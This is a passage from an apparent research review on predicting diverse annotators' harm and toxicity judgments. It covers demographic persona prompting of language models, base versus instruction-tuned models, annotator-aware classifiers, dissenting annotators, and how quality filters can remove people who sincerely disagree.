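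The evidence of an overshoot is convincing for women but less certain for Black annotators, for whom the overshoot is only 0.11 points on the five-point scale. Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed the same ratings and found a standard error of 0.16 points for the gap between Black and Asian annotators. The data include so few Black annotators that the models' shift could be about right for Black Americans in general.

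Overshoot alone also can't explain the harm. If a model's ratings start at the average for all annotators, they are 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and a shift of 0.080 brings them closer, to 0.028 too high. The shift does harm only if the model's ratings start more than 0.012 above that average.

The team reports that instruction-tuned models moved away from human ratings when their ratings rose, so they were probably too strict to begin with. The more a demographic profile raised a model's ratings, the worse their match with human ratings became (correlation −0.93). The profile for Black men shifted the models' ratings by 0.063, close to the actual difference of 0.061, but the match still got worse.

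A developer could therefore remove some of the harm by first correcting how strict the model is overall. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test this correction. It would separate errors in predicting everyone's ratings from errors specific to one group, but it would not give the model accurate information about women's ratings.

Politeness ratings show the same effect in reverse. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most profiles raised the models' ratings and so brought them closer to people's, even when the group's own ratings differed from the average in the opposite direction. For example, Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but their profile made the models rate emails as more polite.

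### Base models and role-play

In base models, profiles improved the match for every group. The average gain was 0.014, and 10 of the 11 base models improved. The test included base versions of 11 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, so the team could compare pairs that differ mainly in their later training. The team identifies instruction tuning as a possible source of the harm.

Some of the base models' gain on offensiveness again came from a general correction. Without a profile, they rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings. But the differences between profiles were fairly accurate for race. The shifts for Black and White annotators differed by 0.075, compared with an actual difference of 0.070. In instruction-tuned models, the shifts differed by 0.106.

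A developer who switched to a base model would still get worse predictions on average. Without profiles, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base models, so a gain of 0.014 closes less than a fifth of the gap.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in answers to 59 survey questions about economics. When base models answered as members of a group, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as the real ones. In instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the differences were about twice as large as the real ones.

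The team also asked the models to estimate what share of the group would choose each answer. The instruction-tuned versions usually did better at this than the base models. They may have picked up useful information about groups, which role-play then distorts. This could explain some of the conflicting results on prompting, although opinions about the economy are very different from judgments of toxic comments.

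### Better agreement from one to three attributes

The most favorable results for role-play come from Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*. They prompted five open-weight models with all 255 combinations of eight attributes from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. They measured agreement using weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

| Model | No profile | Best combination | All eight attributes |
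|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, political affiliation) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | None better than no profile | 0.072 |

Four of the five models did better with one to three attributes than with none, and no model did best with all eight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen attributes help but that adding more hurts performance.

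However, the best of 255 combinations will look good partly by luck, and the team seems to have picked the winners on the same ratings it used to score them. Single attributes are a fairer test. Of the 40 pairings of one attribute with one model, seven significantly improved agreement and 19 significantly reduced it.

Adding a profile also changed the prompt's instruction from rating the text's overall toxicity to predicting how a person with certain attributes would rate it. Some of the gain could come from asking about a person's reaction, regardless of that person's attributes.

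LGBTQ status is part of the best combination of attributes for three models, but this doesn't show that they became better at predicting LGBTQ annotators' ratings. About 82% of the ratings came from heterosexual people, so the prompt usually described the annotator as heterosexual. When Qwen received only this attribute, its accuracy rose from 21% to 39%, but its accuracy averaged over the five possible ratings rose only from 24% to 26%.

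That pattern suggests that Qwen mainly chose the most common rating, "not at all toxic", more often. Annotators gave this rating 52% of the time, so a model whose toxicity ratings are too high can improve a lot by lowering them for all annotators. The scores combine all annotators, and there is no shuffled control, so the study can't show whether Qwen improved this way or by capturing real differences between the groups.

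The team's own account of which attributes help supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier to learn which words each group treats as signs of toxicity. Groups responded to words most similarly when divided by race or LGBTQ status, yet both attributes appear in several of the best combinations. If the prompts worked by telling the models how groups differ, one would expect the most helpful attributes to be those whose groups respond most differently.

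On offensiveness, Kamruzzaman and colleagues used the same ratings as Occhipinti and colleagues, and their results agree much better. Only Qwen improved significantly, from 0.205 to 0.256 when it received the annotator's race. Any single attribute made Gemma and Llama worse, with Gemma falling from 0.248 to 0.191 or lower. The two studies therefore conflict mainly because toxicity and offensiveness gave different results and one team looked for the best prompt while the other looked at each group.

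### Asking how many people would object

*From Fallback to Frontline* asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic, rather than to role-play one person's reaction. It compared these estimates with labels from members of those groups. Each of the 120 comments was labelled by an average of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. Other people also estimated the percentages, without seeing the labels.

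For all three groups, a single estimate from one of the better models was closer to the truth than a single person's estimate. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

This sounds surprising, but a few labels are a very rough measure of a group. If a share $f$ of the group would call a comment toxic, the average of $n$ random members' labels has an expected squared error of $f(1-f)/n$. A model is the better guide when

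$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} < \frac{f(1-f)}{n}$$

where bias is the model's systematic error and variance measures how much its answers vary between runs. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic and a model always answers 75%. Its squared error is 0.0225. One woman's label has an expected squared error of 0.24, and it takes 11 women to do better than the model.

The result is useful for a developer who can afford only a few labels, but it sets a low standard. For the comment in this example, the average of four women's labels is typically off by about 24 percentage points. Collecting more labels keeps reducing that error, but asking the same model again does little to remove its bias.

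The three prompting studies measure different things:

| | Occhipinti and colleagues | Kamruzzaman and colleagues | *From Fallback to Frontline* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Rate as a member of the group | Rate as a person with these attributes | Estimate what share of the group would object |
| Correct answer | The group's spread of ratings | An individual annotator's rating | Share of group members who objected |
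| Compared with | Same model without a profile | Same model without a profile | People's labels and estimates |
| Models | 23 open-weight, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 5 open-weight, 3 to 12 billion parameters | Open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 |

A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. If it correctly estimates that 60% of women would object, it still can't tell which women would. It may also get close to the right percentage for women by estimating what people in general would say, without knowing anything about women in particular.

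### Knowing where groups differ

To test for that kind of knowledge, the team behind *From Fallback to Frontline* looked at differences between groups. If $f(x,g)$ is the share of group $g$ who call comment $x$ toxic, the actual difference between two groups is

$$\Delta(x) = f(x, g_1) - f(x, g_2)$$

Across all comments, the team correlated the estimated differences between the two groups with the actual differences. A model that gives the same answer for both groups gets no credit on this measure, even if that answer is accurate.

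For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view and 0.34 for GPT-5.1 in its best setting, which is not a significant difference. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for human estimates and below 0.08 for several models, including GPT-5.1 when it reasoned at length, though GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it reasoned less. Even the highest correlations are low, so neither people nor models predicted well which comments would divide the groups.

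Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse, although it had helped somewhat in the group-level results of Wang and colleagues. For example, a Qwen model had to estimate how many non-binary people would call a comment containing the phrase "men are trash" toxic. Its reasoning focused on whom the comment attacked, and because non-binary people were not the target, it gave an estimate of 42%, when the actual figure was 89%.

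This is a serious weakness for predicting minority judgments, because it is easy to invent a plausible argument about what a group should find offensive. The model's argument also relied on the assumption that people object mainly to attacks on their own group, which was wrong here.

The team also tested the models on the chatbot conversations in DICES. Estimates were generally worse for less common groups, such as Black annotators compared with White ones. For all 16 models, estimates also got worse as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women.

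Part of the increase may come from the reference labels, which become noisier as the group gets smaller. But narrower groups were not always harder. Several models had a lower error for Generation Z men with no more than a high school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

The researchers recommend prompting language models to judge for broad groups when labels are scarce, and using human annotators for small or very specific groups. Prompting is therefore weakest for the groups where developers have the fewest labels and the most reason to want a substitute for annotators.

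### Newer models

No published study appears to test whether the leading models of late 2026 match minority annotators' harm ratings better when given a demographic profile. *From Fallback to Frontline* included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but asked them for group percentages. The commercial models Wang and colleagues prompted with profiles, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small and older. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) covers race and gender profiles for toxicity, but with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

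Researchers have tested more recent models on other questions. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), simulated people rated motives and character. The study included Claude models up to Fable 5.1, run in October 2026.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fill in a workplace survey as Lithuanian employees. Switching a simulated employee between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the employee's level of education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44. Models therefore don't exaggerate group differences on every subject, and the stereotypes that Occhipinti and colleagues found may be specific to questions about offense.

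Better models might make fewer of these mistakes, but existing tests give little basis for predicting that. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, a model's size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped. The base models improved for every group, but companies don't release the base versions of their leading models, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note.

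## Annotators who disagree with most others, whatever their demographics

Even an accurate demographic profile can't describe someone whose judgments differ from those of their own group. Majority vote overrules such dissenting annotators more than anyone else, and only their labels identify them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict dissenting annotators by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, 22 of which concern toxic, hateful or abusive text. The algorithms could use annotators' other labels and in some cases the text, but no demographics.

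### Measuring how much one person disagrees

For each text a person labeled, the team calculated the share of other annotators who chose a different label. The average of these shares is the person's disagreement score. Suppose Ana labels three comments. One of four other annotators disagrees with her about the first, all four disagree about the second, and one of two disagrees about the third. Her score is (0.25 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.58.

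The score counts all disagreements equally, so choosing 4 when others chose 5 counts as much as choosing 1. It is also noisy, because the team cut large datasets down to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators. That left the Measuring Hate Speech data with 1.6 labels per text, so the score often compares an annotator with only one other.

The team then fitted a regression to the errors:

$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D Z^D_{da} + \beta_S Z^S_{da} + \gamma Z^C_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

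Here $Y_{mda}$ is the error of algorithm $m$ for annotator $a$ in dataset $d$, calculated as the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating range so that different rating scales are comparable. The term $\alpha_{md}$ is the algorithm's general level of error on that dataset. The $Z$ terms are the annotator's disagreement score, the share of texts the annotator did not label, and the number of test labels (on a log scale), all measured in standard deviations.

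The mean squared error of predictions was 0.025 higher for annotators whose disagreement score was one standard deviation higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), which is equivalent to 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If predictions for a typical annotator are off by about one point, predictions for an annotator with this higher disagreement score are off by about 1.2 points.

This is partly unavoidable because one of the 15 algorithms, Example Mean, predicts the average of the other labels on the same text and must do worse for people who disagree with those labels. But the result barely changed when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out the simple averages, or any other family of algorithms, so methods that learn about each annotator have the same weakness.

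### Worse than for others, but perhaps better than before

The regression compares dissenters with other annotators. It doesn't compare an annotator-aware model with a majority-vote model, and the two comparisons can point in opposite directions, as these invented errors show:

| Annotator | Same prediction for everyone | Annotator-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| One standard deviation more disagreement | 0.150 | 0.105 |

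In this hypothetical case, the annotator-aware model still does worse for the dissenter than for the typical annotator, by the 0.025 that the team measured, but it has reduced the dissenter's error by 0.045 and the typical annotator's by only 0.020. The team would have had to estimate the effect of disagreement separately for each algorithm to find out whether anything like this happened.

The appendix allows a partial comparison with majority-vote models, because Example Mean, like them, gives every annotator the same prediction for a text. Most families of algorithms had lower errors than the simple averages, but on some datasets Example Mean had the lowest error, so modeling individual annotators brought no overall benefit there.

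Example Mean is a hard baseline to beat, though. The team made sure every test text also had at least one label in the training data, which a platform wouldn't have for a new comment. Squared error also favors averages over algorithms that must output a single rating. And because these scores combine all annotators in a dataset, they don't show whether predictions for dissenters got better or worse.

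### Why having fewer labels seemed not to matter

The team expected worse predictions for annotators who had labeled few texts, but found no significant effect (0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003). The result is surprising because Davani and colleagues' model improved when they dropped annotators with few labels.

However, the regression may provide little information about such people. Only 5% of labels were in the test set, so someone with 20 labels contributed one test label on average, and the team weighted each annotator in proportion to their number of test labels. The result therefore mostly reflects people who labeled a lot.

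Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would probably lower the error, but possibly by discouraging the dissent that annotator-aware models are meant to preserve. The advice makes sense when annotators disagree because some misunderstood the task, but less so when they have different opinions.

### Three ways to train on disputed hate speech

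Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at disputed texts instead of dissenting people. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about roughly half of the posts. The team trained three versions of BERT:

1. The first learned from majority-vote labels, also called hard labels.
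2. The second learned from soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each label. If two chose "hate speech" and one "offensive", the targets are 0.67 and 0.33. Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were.
3. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, following Davani and colleagues' design. For the final prediction, the team averaged the probabilities from all the outputs.

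The table gives results on about 1,900 test posts, 950 of them disputed. The row for predictions that match neither label is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts: matches the majority label | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts: matches a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
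| Disputed posts: matches neither | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts that most called offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues describe the predictions on disputed posts as about 70% aligned with the majority and 30% with the minority. The 70% seems to include predictions that matched no annotator's label, since accuracy against the majority label was below 58%. Either way, the three models' predictions matched the minority about equally often, so neither alternative to hard labels gave dissenters noticeably more influence.

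The team concludes that all three methods fail on disputed posts, and that separate outputs fail worst. But they measured accuracy against the majority label. A model that sided with dissenters more often would score lower, so a low score is not in itself evidence that the model represents dissenters badly.

A fairer measure is the share of individual annotators' labels that the predictions match. If every disputed post split two to one, a model that gives one answer per post could match at most 67% of these labels. On that assumption, the hard-label model matched about 48%, the soft-label model 49% and the averaged separate outputs 47%. Separate outputs still didn't help on this measure, but they did little harm.

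### How averaging removes dissent

Suppose a model's outputs for three annotators give a post probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 of being hate speech. The third output correctly predicts that annotator's dissent. But the average is 0.43, so the final prediction is "not hate speech" and doesn't reflect the dissent, just as a majority vote wouldn't.

With 106 outputs, a dissenter has even less influence. If one output is 0.9 and the other 105 are 0.2, the average is 0.207. The dissenter cast one of the post's three original votes, but their output is only one of 106 in the average, and most of the others are predictions for annotators who never labeled the post.

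Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can remove minority views that individual outputs have learned. They could have checked this by comparing each output with its own annotator's labels, but they report only the averaged predictions. Their experiment shows that averaging fails to preserve dissent, but not whether the individual outputs had learned any. Orlikowski and colleagues kept each annotator's prediction separate, and in their tests annotator IDs brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one. Gordon and colleagues' juries also average predictions, but whoever runs the classifier can choose which annotators to include.

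The outputs may also have had too little training data. HateXplain has no demographic information, so the team identified annotators only by who gave which labels. It included the 106 people who had each labeled at least 50 training posts. The 15,383 training posts have about 46,000 labels. Even if these 106 people gave all of them, each output would have been trained on about 435 labels on average, compared with thousands per annotator in the Gab data.

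### More labels from fewer people

A newer dataset avoids the shortage of labels per person. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, so each person gave about 2,240 labels.

Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments, but further from them on comments where everyone agreed. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs reliably identified which comments were contested. This is a problem for Muhumuza and colleagues' proposal that platforms send posts to human reviewers when a model is unsure. In their test on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", the averaged outputs had lower confidence in their mistakes than the hard-label model did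 (0.50 compared with 0.71), but this doesn't show that a model can pick out disputed posts in general.

Overall scores also may not show whose judgments a model misses. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models they trained had fairly similar macro-F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much as sexist, including religious advice about modesty, even when given the annotators' own definition of sexism, while the trained models missed implicit sexism.

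### Grouping annotators who agree

If single annotators give too few labels, a model could pool the labels of people who judge alike, without asking about their demographics. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this in four steps:

1. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts that both labeled.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts annotators into groups with high agreement, usually three.
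3. Each group's majority label becomes that group's label for a text.
4. A model learns to predict each group's label, and a majority vote of the group predictions gives the final answer.

The study covers 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, most of them in African languages. The team clustered annotators in 15 of these, including six on hate speech. The table shows macro-F1 on those six for models whose outputs all share a text encoder.

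| Language | Trained on majority vote | One output per annotator | One output per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 71.6 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| English | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Oromo | 64.6 | 61.9 | 71.9 |
| Somali | 50.4 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Tigrinya | 67.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Grouping annotators worked better than separate outputs in three languages and worse in the other three. Belay and colleagues report that grouping improved more consistently on entirely separate models for each annotator, which perform worst when some annotators give few labels.

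Majority-vote training seems to have failed in English, which makes both methods look much better by comparison. About 9% of the English posts are hate speech, so a model that always predicts "not hate speech" would get a macro-F1 of about 47.5, almost exactly the baseline's reported score.

The bigger limitation is that the team tested all the models against majority-vote labels. The higher scores show that groups can help predict the majority, but they provide no evidence about dissenters. Dissenters can be outvoted first within their own group and then by the other groups. Even if the clustering puts all the dissenters in one group, that group gets only one vote in three.

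A developer could keep the groups' predictions separate instead. Sorensen and colleagues' clusters suggest that this would work better for ratings of chatbot safety than for the toxicity data. But an annotator who agrees with nobody still ends up in a group, and the group's label replaces their own.

### Rules that show what a person objects to

Oesterling and colleagues model each annotator separately with readable rules, which also show what the person objects to. They first had a language model check each conversation for a list of concepts, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: asks a follow-up question". They then fitted each person's rules, which are combinations of concepts that predict when that person marks a conversation unsafe. If none of the combinations occurs, the prediction is "safe".

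To find dissent, researchers compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators, for example, objected when a chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but it is reasonable to worry that a friendly question encourages the user to continue.

The team also checked whether the method could recover known differences. They had the same language model label texts under two sets of instructions, one treating weapons as safe and the other treating drugs as safe. As expected, the rules fitted to the first set of labels relied on drug-related concepts, and those fitted to the second relied on weapon-related concepts.

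On two larger safety datasets, the rules predicted between 71% and 91% of labels correctly. Those labels came from five language models acting as annotators and from the datasets' own ground truth, so the figures don't show how well the rules predict individual people's labels. For one of the language models, the rules identified only 47% of the texts it had marked unsafe. The method predicts "safe" whenever no rule applies, so at this miss rate it could overlook many of a dissenter's objections.

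Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a classifier flags whatever any group considers harmful. This would stop the majority from outvoting people who are stricter than average, but more lenient people would be worse off. Someone would also have to check the rules first, or the classifier could reproduce a group's misunderstanding of the instructions.

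### Telling dissent from carelessness

Dataset creators often remove annotators whose labels look unreliable, and many of their filters treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. Suppose everyone else labels two of ten conversations unsafe. A careless annotator who always clicks "safe" disagrees with them on two conversations. A careful but strict annotator, who flags those two and three others, disagrees with them on three. A filter based on agreement would remove the strict annotator first.

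Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that real filters make this kind of mistake. They tested three common filtering methods on DICES-350, whose creators had rejected 19 of 123 annotators as careless after several kinds of checks, and on a survey of crowdworkers in which 40 of 207 had been rejected. On DICES-350, the two better methods were most accurate when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators, far fewer than the 15% its creators had rejected. On the survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody. When the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average labels moved away from those of the sincere annotators.

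Most of the careless annotators had labeling patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly rather than random answers. Carelessness is therefore less likely to explain most of the higher error that Lowmanstone and colleagues found for dissenters, although this evidence comes from two datasets and may not hold for the other 45 or so.

Muhumuza and colleagues also compared the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or only offensive, the team divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If Ana highlights four words and Ben highlights three of them plus one other, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

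The average overlap in highlighted words was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. That fits a real difference about where hate begins better than it fits misreading. But even a careless reader would notice and highlight a slur. The team accepts that three labels per post are too few to separate dissent from noise.

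With more labels per person, researchers could combine several checks. Bazaid and Zubiaga, for instance, included both repeated comments and comments with known answers in their batches. The table shows how different annotators' labels would typically look.

| Annotator | Agrees with others | Same answer to a repeated text | Answers depend on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent dissenter | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
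| Clicks at random | Rarely | Often not | No |
| Always gives the same answer | Often, if it is the common one | Yes | No |
| Misunderstood the task | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

Giving annotators the same text more than once reveals random clicking, and checking whether their answers vary with the text reveals people who always give the same answer. Neither check distinguishes a dissenter from someone who misunderstood the task, because both people apply a rule consistently. Telling them apart requires reading the annotator's rule, as Oesterling and colleagues did, or asking the annotator. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues also recommend evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers.

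Some dissenting labels are removed before anyone can apply such checks. Bazaid and Zubiaga tightened their recruitment rules after a pilot in which some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest, including those of one person who was born and lived outside the region. This made sense for a study of judgments within each country, but it also removed people who may have disagreed because of their different background. When Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues looked for datasets that still included the labels of rejected annotators, only two of the 22 they considered were usable. For most of the others, nobody can check whether the people removed were careless or just disagreed.
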